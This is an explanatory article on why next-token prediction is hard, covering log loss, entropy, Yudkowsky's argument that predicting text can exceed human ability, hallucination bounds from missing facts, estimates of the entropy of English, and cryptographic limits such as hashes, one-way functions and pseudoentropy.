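# Computational and informational barriers to predicting text

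## Next-token prediction, its error measure and the question of a human ceiling

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers train it on a very large collection of writing, most of it by people, to predict each next piece of a text from everything before it. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude start as models of this kind and become assistants through further training. Since 2023 people have argued about whether a model that only learns to predict what humans wrote will stop somewhere near human ability. The answer depends a good deal on why a given word is hard to predict. Explaining that precisely requires some definitions, starting with how developers score a prediction.

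### Tokens, contexts and log loss

A model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words, numerals or punctuation marks from the model's fixed vocabulary. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) used one small open model, OLMo 2 1B, which has a vocabulary of 100,278 tokens. On ordinary web text, a token averaged 4.79 characters.

The tokens the model has already processed are its context. The model uses the context to compute a predicted distribution, which gives every token in the vocabulary a probability, with the probabilities adding up to 1. After "she filled the kettle and made a pot of", a decent model might give "tea" 0.85 and "coffee" 0.1, and divide the remaining 0.05 among all the other tokens. Then the actual next token joins the context, and the model predicts again.

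In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), Claude Shannon, the mathematician who founded information theory, generated text by hand from next-symbol statistics. To use a single letter as context, he picked a letter at random from a book, opened the book at another page, read until that letter appeared, wrote down the letter after it, and repeated the process with the new letter. With a single word as context, he got strings like "frontal attack on an English writer", where each word follows plausibly from the last but the passage as a whole means nothing. He stopped there because the next stage would have taken an enormous amount of labour. Current models do the equivalent with contexts of thousands of tokens.

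The score for one prediction is the log loss, minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that occurred:

loss = −log₂ q(token)

The loss is measured in bits if the logarithm is base 2 and in nats if it is natural (1 bit is about 0.69 nats). If the model gave the correct token probability 1/2, the loss is 1 bit. If it gave 1/1,000, the loss is log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. The loss is zero if the model was certain of the correct token and infinite if it gave that token probability zero, so a model should never rule anything out completely. Spreading probability evenly over OLMo's vocabulary would give a loss of 16.6 bits on every token.

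The logarithm is practical because the probability of a whole document is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before, and logarithms turn that product into a sum. The losses on the individual tokens add up to minus the log probability of the document. This total is also a code length, roughly the number of bits that a compression program using the model's predictions would need to store the text. During training, an optimisation procedure adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to lower the average loss. Every token counts equally in that average, whether it is a comma or the answer to a hard arithmetic problem.

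### Entropy, and what the loss is made of

Suppose the next token really is uncertain, and the possible tokens have true probabilities p. The entropy of the token is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0. Predicting text calls for conditional entropy, because the context changes the probabilities of the next symbol. Shannon defined the conditional entropy of y given x as the average of the entropy of y for each value of x, weighted by how often that value occurs. He also showed that knowing x never increases the average uncertainty about y, so a longer context can only lower the conditional entropy of the next symbol or leave it unchanged.

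Shannon estimated the redundancy of English at roughly 50%, counting statistical structure over distances of up to about eight letters. This means that the entropy is about half what it would be if all letters were equally likely and independent. Scheibner and colleagues ran four models on web text and found that the average loss per character was still falling at contexts of about 10,000 characters, with no sign of a plateau. These losses are upper bounds on the conditional entropy, since no model's average loss can be lower than that.

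The reason is a short identity. Let p be the true distribution of the next token given the context and q the model's. For any token, log 1/q equals log 1/p plus log p/q. Averaging both sides over tokens drawn from p gives

expected loss = entropy of p + divergence of q from p

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log p/q. It is never negative and is zero only when q matches p exactly, so a model minimizes its expected loss by reporting the true probabilities. A model that gives 0.9 to heads on a fair coin has an expected loss of about 1.74 bits, of which 1 bit is entropy and 0.74 comes from the wrong probabilities. The first term, averaged over contexts, is the conditional entropy. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) identifies this as the loss of the best possible predictor and attributes it to relevant information that is absent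 from the input.

Two predictions can have the same loss but different amounts of entropy and divergence. A model that gives heads a probability of 1/2 on a fair coin has a loss of 1 bit, all of it entropy. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) gives an example from the computer scientist Terry Winograd in which all the loss is divergence. City councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence, and the model has to predict who "they" are. A human reader is sure that "they" are the councilmen, so the entropy of the answer is 0. Language models of around 2016 gave the two groups about equal probability, so their loss was also about 1 bit.

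The loss alone does not show which case applies. Arora and Goyal point out that a corpus alone is not enough to determine how much of a model's loss is entropy, and that one has to ask humans. Asking humans works for the councilmen example but works badly for text that human readers cannot predict either, because a reader's uncertainty is then weak evidence about whether the context determines the answer.

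The other common way to estimate the floor is to extrapolate. Arora and Goyal use the Chinchilla scaling law, a formula that researchers at DeepMind fitted in 2022 to the losses of models of many sizes. For a model with N parameters trained on D tokens it gives the loss, in nats per token, as

1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

For 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the predicted loss is about 1.94, so the constant makes up about 87% of it. Arora and Goyal interpret the constant as the entropy of language, which depends on their stated assumption that a model would learn the distribution perfectly as N and D grew without limit. But the fit uses only models that were affordable to train. If some tokens are predictable in principle but not by any of these models, the loss on those tokens does not shrink with size and becomes part of the constant. The 1.69 may therefore include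 more than entropy.

Entropy does not measure how much computation a prediction requires. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, object that Shannon's measure assumes an observer with unlimited computational capacity. For example, a line of text might give the product of two primes and then the primes, smaller one first. After "91 =" the continuation is 7 and 13, and its conditional entropy is 0. For a product 600 digits long, the conditional entropy is still 0 because the product determines its factors, although nobody knows a practical way to find them. Majumdar's classification of tasks does not account for computation either. It gives arithmetic and formal proofs a ceiling of perfect reliability because the input determines the output, however long the calculation is.

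### Must a predictor be only as intelligent as the writer?

In April 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and researcher known for his warnings about advanced AI, published a short essay called *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. GPT is the name of OpenAI's series of language models. Yudkowsky asks the reader to imagine predicting the next word of all the text on the internet. He then asks whether the difficulty of that task is capped at the level of human intelligence, or at the intelligence of the smartest person who wrote any of the text.

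In the comments below the essay, he said he was answering the view that developers are only training AIs to imitate human text, that imitation cannot make a system smarter than the text it imitates, and that a model would have no use for abilities that humans lack. Finzi and colleagues describe a similar but more formal belief. The process that generated the data is a perfect model of itself, and no model can achieve a higher expected likelihood, so people often assume that a model cannot extract more structure from the data than went into producing them.

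Yudkowsky replies that no law prevents a predictor from needing more intelligence than the generator has. The loss identity helps to explain his point, because the loss is lowest when q equals p, the distribution of the next token over all the texts that could follow a given context. A writer doesn't have to compute that distribution to produce one continuation, and often knows things that are not yet on the page. The predictor has to assign a probability to every possible continuation using only the text so far.

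Yudkowsky's first example is a list on the internet in which each entry is a product of two primes followed by the two primes. Whoever made the list could choose the primes first and multiply them, but a predictor sees the product first and has to factor it. He grants that GPT will obviously not manage this for primes of any significant size, and offers the example as an illustration of the principle. His next example, a hash followed by its plaintext, works the same way. A hash function turns a text into a short string of characters that is easy to compute from the text but, by design, very hard to trace back to it. He contrasts predicting such text with training a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network has to produce output that a second network cannot tell from real data. The first network could invent a plaintext, hash it, and present the pair with the hash first.

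Other examples involve no cryptography. The results section of a scientific paper reports what an experiment found, and a news story reports what happened on a particular day; perhaps no human would be smart enough to predict either. People also make errors when they talk, and a model scores better if it predicts which ones. Yudkowsky compares the predictor to an actress who knows someone well enough to play their mistakes without being equally prone to them. Some text also takes much longer to write than to read. A person can spend an hour on a rap battle, while GPT-4 has to predict the words in, by his loose guess, 200 serial steps or however many layers the network has.

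The last example, which Yudkowsky calls perhaps the simplest, is a person who makes up random words on request and ends with "mongo". He imagines a mind that hears the earlier words, perhaps also reads the speaker's entire social media history, and gives "mongo" a probability of 20%. If the word counts as one token, the loss is 2.3 bits. He says that GPTs were not at this level. He concludes from all the examples that the task GPTs are trained on is harder than being a human. Several commenters disputed this inference, and he defended it in reply.

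The examples are hard for different reasons, which the essay does not distinguish. "Mongo" is mostly a case of **missing information**. The earlier words do not determine it, so some loss remains however long the predictor computes. Part of what helps Yudkowsky's imagined mind is extra context, the social media history, rather than extra intelligence. The hash is a case of **infeasible computation**. It narrows the plaintext to one or a few candidates, but if the plaintext is not guessable, no predictor that anyone could build will find it. The rap battle is a case of **heavy computation**. A predictor can partly work out a rhyme that sets up a punchline four lines later, but this takes more computation than a model does for one token.

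Several of his examples mix these barriers. A rapper also makes free choices that no amount of computation would reveal in advance. In a results section, some numbers follow from others already printed, such as a percentage from two counts, while the size of the effect comes from a measurement the reader has not seen. Human errors divide similarly. If a pupil always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger, whichever is on top, a predictor can work out the pupil's mistakes after seeing a few of them, but a slip of the finger on a keyboard follows no such rule.

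The loss identity separates loss caused by missing information, which belongs to the entropy term, from loss caused by computational limits, which belongs to the divergence term. It does not separate infeasible computation, as with the hash, from computation that is feasible but demanding, as with the rhyme. Even someone who knew the text's exact entropy and subtracted it from the loss would be left with a single figure covering both.

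## Information missing from the context

Information about a token is missing from the context when the token's conditional entropy is above zero. Suppose a story contains the words "Anna tossed the coin and it came up". "Heads" and "tails" are about equally likely to follow, so the next token's conditional entropy is about 1 bit, and a predictor with unlimited time and memory would still have an average loss of about 1 bit. If Anna swaps in a two-headed coin in the previous sentence, the entropy falls almost to zero and even a fairly weak model will predict the word correctly. Adding a relevant sentence to the context can remove the entropy, while unlimited computation can remove only the divergence term of the loss.

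The mutual information, H(X) − H(X|Y), is the average amount by which reading some extra text Y reduces uncertainty about a token X. It is never negative, but a particular sentence can make a particular token harder to predict. For example, when a detective story clears its main suspect, the culprit's name becomes harder to predict.

### What the predictor already knows

The words "Albert Einstein was born on" don't contain the date. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues note in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that large models seldom get it wrong, because it appears many times in their training text. A model can't learn someone's birthday this way if the only record is a parish register missing from its training text. If it assigns equal probability to all 365 dates, its log loss on the date is log₂ 365, or about 8.5 bits.

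It is easy to put those 8.5 bits in the wrong term. Each person has one true birthday, and every accurate text that completes the sentence gives the same date. Taking p to be the distribution over accurate texts therefore makes the entropy zero in both cases. The 8.5 bits then become divergence, as though a better reasoner could recover them, but no reasoner could if nothing it has read bears on the date. The entropy has to be conditional on everything the predictor has to go on:

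missing information = H(token | context, training text)

This barrier is therefore larger for some predictors than for others. A model's successor may have been trained on the register, and a search tool that adds the register to the context removes the barrier for both models.

### Kinds of missing information

Chance events include coin tosses, lottery draws and slips of the finger. A newspaper report of a lottery draw gives the winning numbers, but nothing written before the draw does. The outcome of a chance event may still be physically determined. The motion of a hand may fix how a die lands, for example, but no text records that motion precisely enough to predict the result.

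Other facts are private to the author, such as what she ate for lunch or which friend she is about to thank. Her other writing or hints earlier in the same document may supply them.

Text written after a model's training data ends is harder to predict when it depends on later events. Polls narrow down an election result without settling it, and models that forecast research results also work from partial evidence. A headline or abstract placed before the main text can reveal the outcome. Scheibner and colleagues' test material included date-stamped BBC news articles, which let researchers test a model on text too recent to be in its training data.

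A predictor that hasn't read an arbitrary fact, such as a birthday or a catalogue number, can only guess it, even if the fact has been in print for decades. No pattern connects such facts to anything else, so they can't be inferred from other text.

The physicists Crutchfield and Feldman (2001), in *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed*, list five reasons why a natural process may look random. The observer may not know the rules, the process may amplify tiny unknown differences, a poor choice of representation or instrument may hide a regularity, the measurements may be inaccurate or too few, or the calculation from measurements to prediction may be too hard. The last reason is computational and would remain even if the observer had all the relevant data. They add that most natural phenomena involve almost all of these at once, which is true of most documents too.

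### Arbitrary facts and hallucination

A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a language model produces with apparent confidence. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. They explain such errors with a model of arbitrary facts. Each question has a fixed set of possible answers, and the correct one is chosen uniformly at random, independently of every other question. Every answer in the training text is either correct or "I don't know".

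The singleton rate is the fraction of training examples whose question is answered exactly once in the training set. It matters because of an estimator that goes back to Alan Turing, which uses the share of items that appear once in a sample to estimate the probability that the next item will be new. If 20% of the birthday statements in a corpus concern people who appear only once, then roughly 20% of future birthday statements will concern people the corpus doesn't cover. The difficulty lies in these missing facts, since a model could memorise the facts that appear once.

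The theorem holds for any training algorithm, with probability at least 99%:

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the singleton rate, E is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, N is the number of training examples and δ measures miscalibration. For birthdays, E is 364. With s at 20%, a billion examples and δ at zero, the bound is about 18.9%. Kalai and colleagues also prove that an efficient algorithm can produce a calibrated model with an error rate of at most about 20% in this case, so the bound is close to tight. With only a million examples, the term in N subtracts nearly 12 percentage points, which makes the bound much weaker.

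*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gave an earlier, narrower version of the result that didn't include questions or "I don't know" responses. *Innovation* (2026) restates that version in terms of the missing mass, the total probability of facts absent from the training data. Kalai and Vempala also found no statistical reason for pretraining to cause hallucinations about facts that tend to appear more than once, such as references to books and articles, or about systematic facts such as arithmetic. Errors on those facts must have a cause other than missing information.

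The assumption that facts are completely independent is extreme. A surname is evidence about nationality, and a researcher's field is evidence about the title of her dissertation. In real text, the context usually contains some evidence about the missing information, and a predictor can use it to reduce its loss.

### How far inference can go: "mongo"

Yudkowsky's imagined mind gives "mongo" a 20% chance, for a loss of 2.3 bits. Suppose a predictor that knows only that somebody is inventing words gives it one chance in a million, for a loss of 19.9 bits. The 17.6-bit improvement has to come from evidence about the speaker, which a predictor can't get by thinking longer about an unknown speaker.

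Raising a word's probability from one in a million to 20% multiplies its odds by 250,000, which is about 18 doublings, so eighteen independent clues that each double the odds are enough. The clues might be that the speaker likes words that end in "o", used "mongo" in a joke years ago, or tends to finish a nonsense phrase on two short syllables. A predictor has to recognise the clues before it can use them, so a more capable one will get more out of the same posts. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky guesses that most of the difficulty lies in working out exactly who is talking, rather than in saying "mongo" once you are that person.

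However, better inference cannot reduce a predictor's average loss below the conditional entropy. Suppose that all the evidence, perfectly used, leaves "mongo" at 20% and eighty other words at 1% each. The minimum average loss over the words the speaker might say is then 5.8 bits. A predictor that put 90% on "mongo" and split the rest evenly would lose only 0.15 bits when the speaker said "mongo", but its average loss would be 7.7 bits.

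One commenter under the essay replied that a mind able to do what Yudkowsky describes would be far beyond superintelligence, and compared predicting a person's random errors to predicting lottery numbers. The comparison is fair if the speaker chose the word more or less at random. If the word came from habits that show in the speaker's posts, a good reader could partly predict it. Yudkowsky stipulates the 20%, but whether anyone's social media history contains 17.6 bits about their next nonsense word is a factual question about people.

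### How unpredictable English is

In 1951, Claude Shannon estimated the unpredictability of English by having people guess the next letter after reading passages of various lengths. Their uncertainty kept falling as the passages grew to about 100 letters, and he put the long-run figure between 0.6 and 1 bit per letter. If all 27 symbols (the letters and the space) were equally likely, the figure would be 4.8 bits, so English is about 80% redundant on this estimate. His 1948 estimate of roughly 50% was lower because it counted structure over only about eight letters.

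Missing context can make even a simple, fully predictable sequence look random. If 0011 repeats forever, an observer who sees only the previous symbol finds that 0 and 1 follow it equally often, and so measures 1 bit of entropy per symbol, the same as for a fair coin. Seeing the previous two symbols is enough to predict every symbol with certainty. Crutchfield and Feldman describe unseen regularities as "converted" to apparent randomness. Any estimate of the entropy of text should therefore be reported with its context length.

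Language models can take Shannon's test with far longer contexts than people can. Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, ran Meta's open model Llama-3.3-70B on 925 Reddit stories and measured a loss of 2.56 nats (3.7 bits) per token. Scheibner and colleagues used contexts of up to about 10,000 characters. De Giuli (2026), in *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model*, read values off their published curves and fitted a formula in which the loss declines towards a constant.

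| Text | Context | Bits per character | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed English, human guessers | up to about 100 letters, extrapolated | 0.6–1.0 | Lufkin and colleagues |
| English | about 100 characters | about 1.3 | De Giuli |
| Reddit stories | all positions in stories of about 100–2,500 tokens | about 1 | Zhong and colleagues |
| Web text, four models | extrapolated to unlimited length | 0.71–0.84 | De Giuli |
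| Wikipedia, one model | extrapolated to unlimited length | 0.69 | De Giuli |
| Poetry, one model | extrapolated to unlimited length | 1.20 | De Giuli |

For the OLMo model on web text, the fitted constant is 0.72 bits per character, or about 3.5 bits per token, which is equivalent to choosing among 11 equally likely tokens. De Giuli's formula comes from a theory in which each document has its own variant of a shared grammar, and the text gradually reveals which variant it uses. The entropy at a given context length is the entropy that would remain if the variant were known, plus the information that the next token still carries about the variant. Only the second part shrinks as the context grows. The extrapolated limits deserve some caution because they depend on this theory and because, for two of the four models, the measured loss was still falling over the last fivefold increase in context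 while the fitted curve was levelling off.

Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy (2026) tested the longest contexts so far in *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language*. They chose several positions in each of 500 old books and 500 long scientific documents, then scored four open models on the same 32 tokens after each position while giving them more and more of the preceding text. As the context grew from 16 tokens to about 100 kilobytes, the models' own uncertainty fell by 1.3 to 1.4 bits per token on the books and by 1.4 to 1.5 on the scientific documents, without reaching a plateau. Each doubling of the context helped, but by roughly a fifth less than the doubling before. The order of the distant text mattered as well as its vocabulary, since the context carried less information about what followed when they shuffled it in blocks and left only the block nearest the target in place.

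Nobody knows how far the uncertainty per letter falls as the context grows. In 1990 Wolfgang Hilberg argued that Shannon's data fitted a decline to zero, which would mean that a long enough context leaves almost no uncertainty per letter. Scheibner and colleagues consider their web-text results consistent with that, although the decline is much slower than data from short contexts would suggest. Lufkin and colleagues found that the gain from doubling the context shrinks by a fifth with each doubling. Such gains add up to a finite total, so the limit could be zero or well above it.

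Uncertainty is also spread unevenly across tokens, which the averages don't show. Scheibner and colleagues find that as the context grows, an increasing fraction of tokens becomes almost perfectly predictable, which accounts for about half of the fall in average entropy. The other half comes from a slow decline in the entropy of the remaining tokens. Poems have higher entropy per character than web text or Wikipedia, and their entropy seems to level off as the context grows. Zhong and colleagues find a similar ordering, with children's stories lowest and poetry highest. Scheibner and colleagues warn that the differences between genres may partly reflect what the models trained on, so they don't necessarily show that poets make freer choices.

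Dependencies between distant tokens are usually weak, so a model needs many examples to distinguish them from chance. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, compare the strength of the correlation at each distance with the sampling noise, which shrinks as one over the square root of the number of training tokens. In their account, a model can use context only up to the distance at which the correlation falls below the noise. They trained models on increasing amounts of simple stories and Wikipedia articles, and the losses matched this account well. A model trained on little text will therefore treat a predictable token as random even when the clue is in its context. This is one reason why every entropy estimate from a language model is an upper bound.

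### What an ideal predictor does

When information is missing, a predictor can do no better than report the right odds. A predictor is calibrated if, for example, outcomes to which it gives a probability of 20% happen about 20% of the time. Training on log loss pushes a model towards calibration. Kalai and colleagues give a short argument for this, using a weak form of calibration. They consider all the responses to which the model gives more than some threshold probability, and define δ as the difference between how often such responses occur in the training distribution and how often the model produces them. The model's probabilities for those responses can be multiplied by a common factor, with all probabilities then rescaled to add up to 1. At a factor of 1, the slope of the loss with respect to that factor has size δ. If δ isn't zero, a small change in the factor lowers the loss, and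 a model flexible enough to make that change will tend to make it during training.

Missing information also explains why a good predictor can be a bad source of facts. If the context doesn't reveal a person's birthday, the ideal predictor gives each date a probability of 1/365. A date sampled from that distribution looks like a definite answer but is wrong 364 times out of 365. The hallucination comes from treating the sampled date as a statement of fact, since the probabilities are as good as the evidence allows.

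A calibrated predictor can still ignore information it has. If it gave every date a probability of 1/365, even for Einstein's birthday, it would be calibrated but lose 8.5 bits, while a predictor that had learned the date from its training text would lose almost none. The ideal predictor uses everything in the context and the training text, and is calibrated about whatever remains uncertain.

Real models are fairly well calibrated, at least before further training turns them into assistants. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterward. Lufkin and colleagues found that the actual loss exceeded the loss implied by the models' own probabilities by no more than 4% at any context length. They caution that this isn't a proper test of calibration, because the two averages can agree even when individual probabilities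 are wrong. Scheibner and colleagues found similar agreement for three of their four models, but the fourth, Qwen3 8B, was overconfident.

A predictor can be well calibrated but uncertain even when no information is missing from the context. Suppose a text gives the product of two 300-digit primes and then the last digit of the smaller one. A predictor that cannot factor the product can assign a probability of 1/4 to each of 1, 3, 7 and 9. Each digit will be correct about a quarter of the time, so the predictor is calibrated, but it loses 2 bits on a token whose conditional entropy is zero.

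## Computation that no feasible predictor can carry out

A predictor given the product of two 300-digit primes has enough information to determine them, but no practical way to compute them. Cryptographers have studied calculations like this since the 1970s because encryption depends on their difficulty, and the definitions they developed apply to text almost unchanged.

### Hashes and their plaintexts

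A hash function returns a string of fixed length, say 256 bits, however long its input is. Any input that produces a given output is a preimage of that output. For a good hash function, nobody knows a much better way to find a preimage than trying inputs one by one.

Suppose a line of text contains the hash of a random 128-bit key, followed by the key itself. There are 2^128 keys and 2^256 possible hashes, so the chance that another key has the same hash is about 1 in 2^128, and the conditional entropy of the key given the hash is practically zero. A predictor that can't search through the keys still has to give almost every bit a probability of about 1/2. Its log loss on the key is nearly 128 bits, and falls slightly short of 128 only because the predictor can try every possibility for the last few bytes once it has seen the rest.

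The outcome is different if there are few possible plaintexts. A six-digit PIN has a million possible values. A predictor that ignores the hash loses 19.9 bits on the PIN, while one that hashes every PIN and compares the results loses nothing. The table shows the longest possible search for four kinds of plaintext, assuming for illustration a machine that computes a trillion hashes per second.

| Plaintext | Possibilities | Bits | Longest search |
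|---|---|---|---|
| Six-digit PIN | 1 million | 19.9 | a millionth of a second |
| Eight random lower-case letters | 209 billion | 37.6 | 0.2 seconds |
| Twelve random digits and letters of either case | 3.2 × 10^21 | 71.5 | about 100 years |
| Random 128-bit key | 3.4 × 10^38 | 128 | about 10^19 years |

A hundred of these machines would find the twelve-character password in about a year, so whether that search is feasible depends on the budget. A million of them would need about ten trillion years to try every 128-bit key.

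Missing information and infeasible computation both limit how well a predictor can infer a long text from its hash. A 256-bit hash can supply at most 256 bits of information about the text. If the text is a 1,000-character story with an entropy of about 1 bit per character, the hash reduces its entropy from about 1,000 bits to about 744. A predictor with unlimited computation would still have a loss of about 744 bits on the story because of the missing information. A feasible predictor can't use the hash, so its loss is about 1,000 bits, with the additional 256 due to infeasible computation.

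A salt is a random string that a program adds to the plaintext before hashing it. If the salt is printed beside the hash, a predictor can include it in every trial and still find a PIN in at most a million trials. If the salt is secret, the type of barrier depends on the salt's length. A 128-bit salt and a PIN together have about 2^148 possible values, so a 256-bit hash almost certainly determines both, but finding them is computationally infeasible. With a 512-bit salt, each of the million PINs fits the hash with about 2^256 different salts. All the PINs remain about equally likely, so the barrier is 19.9 bits of missing information.

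### One-way functions

A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to invert on almost all inputs. Finzi and colleagues use the standard definition, which has two conditions. Some algorithm must compute f(x) in polynomial time, which means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of n, the length of x in bits. And for a uniformly random x, every polynomial-time algorithm A must satisfy

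Pr[A(f(x)) is a preimage of f(x)] < 1/n^c

for every constant c, once n is large enough.

The algorithm A may make random choices and use a polynomial amount of advice prepared for inputs of length n. This advice can be anything, including the parameters of a language model. So if f is one-way, no polynomial-size model that runs in polynomial time can invert it, however much it was trained.

The definition doesn't mention log loss, but a short argument connects the two. Suppose for simplicity that f never gives the same output for two inputs, and that a predictor shown f(x) has an average total loss of L bits on x. Now use the predictor to write a guess at x, drawing each token from its predicted distribution. The guess is exactly right with probability at least 2^(−L). If no feasible algorithm inverts f with probability above γ, it follows that

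L ≥ log₂(1/γ)

A predictor with time for only a million trials has about one chance in 2^108 of finding a 128-bit key, so its log loss on the key must be at least about 108 bits.

Finzi and colleagues trained a language model on a small problem of this kind. They used rule 30, which updates a row of on–off cells by setting each cell according to its own state and those of its two neighbours. The rule is easy to run forwards, but researchers believe it is hard to run backwards. The team drew a row of 32 random cells and applied the rule four times. The model then had to predict the final row from the starting row with h of the starting cells removed. It lacked the information in those cells, so the lowest possible loss is about h bits.

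The model reached that loss, but the training computation it needed grew exponentially with h. This fits a strategy of trying all 2^h ways to fill in the missing cells and dropping those that conflict with the output as it appears. Rule 30 is not a function that cryptographers use, and the experiment is small, but it shows that a trained network can learn to search, and that the computation needed for the search grows as steeply as the theory predicts.

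### Pseudorandom text and time-bounded entropy

A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random string, called the seed, into a much longer one. No polynomial-time test can tell its output from truly random bits with more than a negligible advantage. Andrew Yao showed in 1982 that a generator meets this standard exactly when no polynomial-time predictor, given the bits so far, can guess the next one noticeably better than chance. Cryptographers can build such a generator from any one-way function.

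Programs often use pseudorandom generators. Finzi and colleagues give the example of Jax, a machine learning library that makes random numbers by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on with the seed as the key. Imagine a log file that prints a million bits from such a generator but not its 128-bit seed. The seed determines the whole file, so the file's entropy is at most 128 bits. The context doesn't contain the information needed to predict roughly the first 128 bits. After that, the context determines every bit, but a feasible predictor can't work them out, so its loss stays at 1 bit per bit. If the programmer had used 42 as the seed, a predictor could try the obvious seeds and then predict the rest of the file almost perfectly.

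Shannon's entropy gives 128 bits for this file, which describes a predictor that nobody could build. Finzi and colleagues define an alternative that limits the predictor's running time. They consider every program that assigns probabilities to the data X within T steps and can also generate samples within T steps. From these they select the program P* with the smallest total of

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

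where |P| is the length of the program in bits and the second term is its average loss. The time-bounded entropy is the loss part of that total:

H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)]

A program's length has to count against it because otherwise the program could contain an enormous table of answers, such as the hash of every password up to some length. The length of P* is itself a measure, called epiplexity. Time-bounded entropy can't be lower than Shannon entropy, since no program's average loss can be. In a conditional version, the program receives some data, such as a hash, and predicts the rest.

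For a generator G that stretches k random bits to n, Finzi and colleagues prove that the entropy for polynomial-time observers satisfies

n − 2 − nε < H_poly(G(seed)) ≤ n + c

Here ε is the largest advantage that any polynomial-time test has in distinguishing the output from random bits, and c is a fixed constant. The Shannon entropy of the same output is only k. For example, with a 256-bit seed, a million bits of output and an ε below one in a million, the Shannon entropy is 256 bits and the time-bounded entropy is at least 999,997 bits.

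The lower bound holds because a program that predicted the output well could also test for randomness. Probabilities add up to 1, so on truly random strings of n bits, any program's loss is below n − j with probability at most 2^(−j). If a program regularly saved 20 bits on the generator's output, a low loss would therefore be strong evidence that a string came from the generator. By definition, no polynomial-time test can provide such evidence.

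### Pseudoentropy

Time-bounded entropy applies to a whole body of data. An older concept, pseudoentropy, helps to analyse individual tokens. Håstad, Impagliazzo, Levin and Luby introduced it in their work on building pseudorandom generators from one-way functions. A random variable X has pseudoentropy of at least k bits if there is a variable Y, with Shannon entropy of at least k bits, that no polynomial-time test can tell from X. The million-bit output in the last example has 256 bits of entropy but a million bits of pseudoentropy, because no polynomial-time test can tell it from a uniformly random string. A token's conditional pseudoentropy is, loosely, the entropy it appears to have to a reader who sees the context and can do only feasible computation.

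Vadhan and Zheng (2011), in *Characterizing Pseudoentropy and Simplifying Pseudorandom Generator Constructions*, connected this to the divergence term of the loss. They proved that a token's pseudoentropy exceeds its conditional entropy by at least δ exactly when no polynomial-time algorithm can bring its divergence from the true distribution down to δ. The result requires the token to come from a set of polynomial size, which a model's vocabulary satisfies. Apart from negligible terms, it means that

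lowest feasible loss = conditional entropy + pseudoentropy gap

In theory, the divergence term can be divided into the pseudoentropy gap, which no feasible predictor could remove, and the rest, which a better feasible predictor could. Nobody can do this for real text, because measuring the gap would require proving that no efficient algorithm does better.

Vadhan and Zheng apply the result to a random n-bit string x and its image f(x) under a one-way function. Anyone who has both strings can compute f(x) from x and check that they match, so the complete pair can't pass for something much more random. A reader who receives f(x) and then x one bit at a time can't do this check until the end. A language model reads a hash and its plaintext in the same way. Next-bit pseudoentropy adds up the pseudoentropy of each bit given the bits before it, and for this pair they proved that

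next-bit pseudoentropy of (f(x), x) ≥ n + log₂ n

The true entropy of the pair is n, because x determines f(x). By the sampling argument from the previous section, if the total divergence on x were less than log₂ n, drawing x from the algorithm's predictions would invert f with probability above 1/n, and f wouldn't be one-way. So the total is at least log₂ n, and by the chain rule for divergence, the average over the n bits of x is at least (log₂ n)/n. The equivalence then converts this divergence into pseudoentropy.

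For n = 128, the formula gives a gap of only 7 bits, whereas people expect a feasible predictor to lose nearly 128 bits on a key put through a real hash. The theorem has to hold for every one-way function, including some that hide very little. For example, a function could copy most of x into its output and scramble only (log₂ n)² bits. With n = 1,024, it would reveal 924 bits and scramble 100. If the scrambling is good enough, this function still meets the definition, because the number of ways to fill in the scrambled part grows faster than any power of n. But a predictor can lose at most (log₂ n)² bits on x.

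A stronger assumption about f gives a larger gap. In the general form of the theorem, the gap is about log₂(1/γ), where γ is again the limit on the probability of inverting f. If no feasible algorithm can invert f with probability above 2^(−αn), the gap is αn bits, which is proportional to the length of the plaintext. For a good hash function, people expect α to be close to 1, which means that an attacker can do little better than guess. They expect this because attempts to break such functions have failed, not because the theorem proves it.

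### Text that is easy to write and infeasible to predict

An appendix to *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) contains an example close to Yudkowsky's list of products and their prime factors. The texts have the form "The prime factors of m are p₁ × p₂", where p₁ and p₂ are random primes of n/4 digits with the smaller one first, and spaces pad the text to n characters. A program can write such texts quickly by drawing random numbers until two of them pass a primality test.

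A model that works token by token cannot store two primes that it chose before printing m, so it has to factor m when it reaches the word "are". Cao and Vempala assume that, for large enough n, no polynomial-time algorithm can factor the product of two random n-bit primes more than 1% of the time. They conclude that for large n, the statistical distance between the texts of any ordinary language model and the real ones is at least 0.99, because the model hardly ever gets the factors right. Statistical distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no outcomes in common.

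Factoring is infeasible only when the numbers are large enough. Cao and Vempala's sample prompt asks for the factors of 49990139543, which a computer can find by trying divisors up to 223,584. Their assumption guarantees only a small loss. A success rate of at most 1% means an average loss of at least log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, on a pair of primes that may be hundreds of digits long. The real loss is presumably much higher, but proving that would require a stronger assumption, as it does for hashes.

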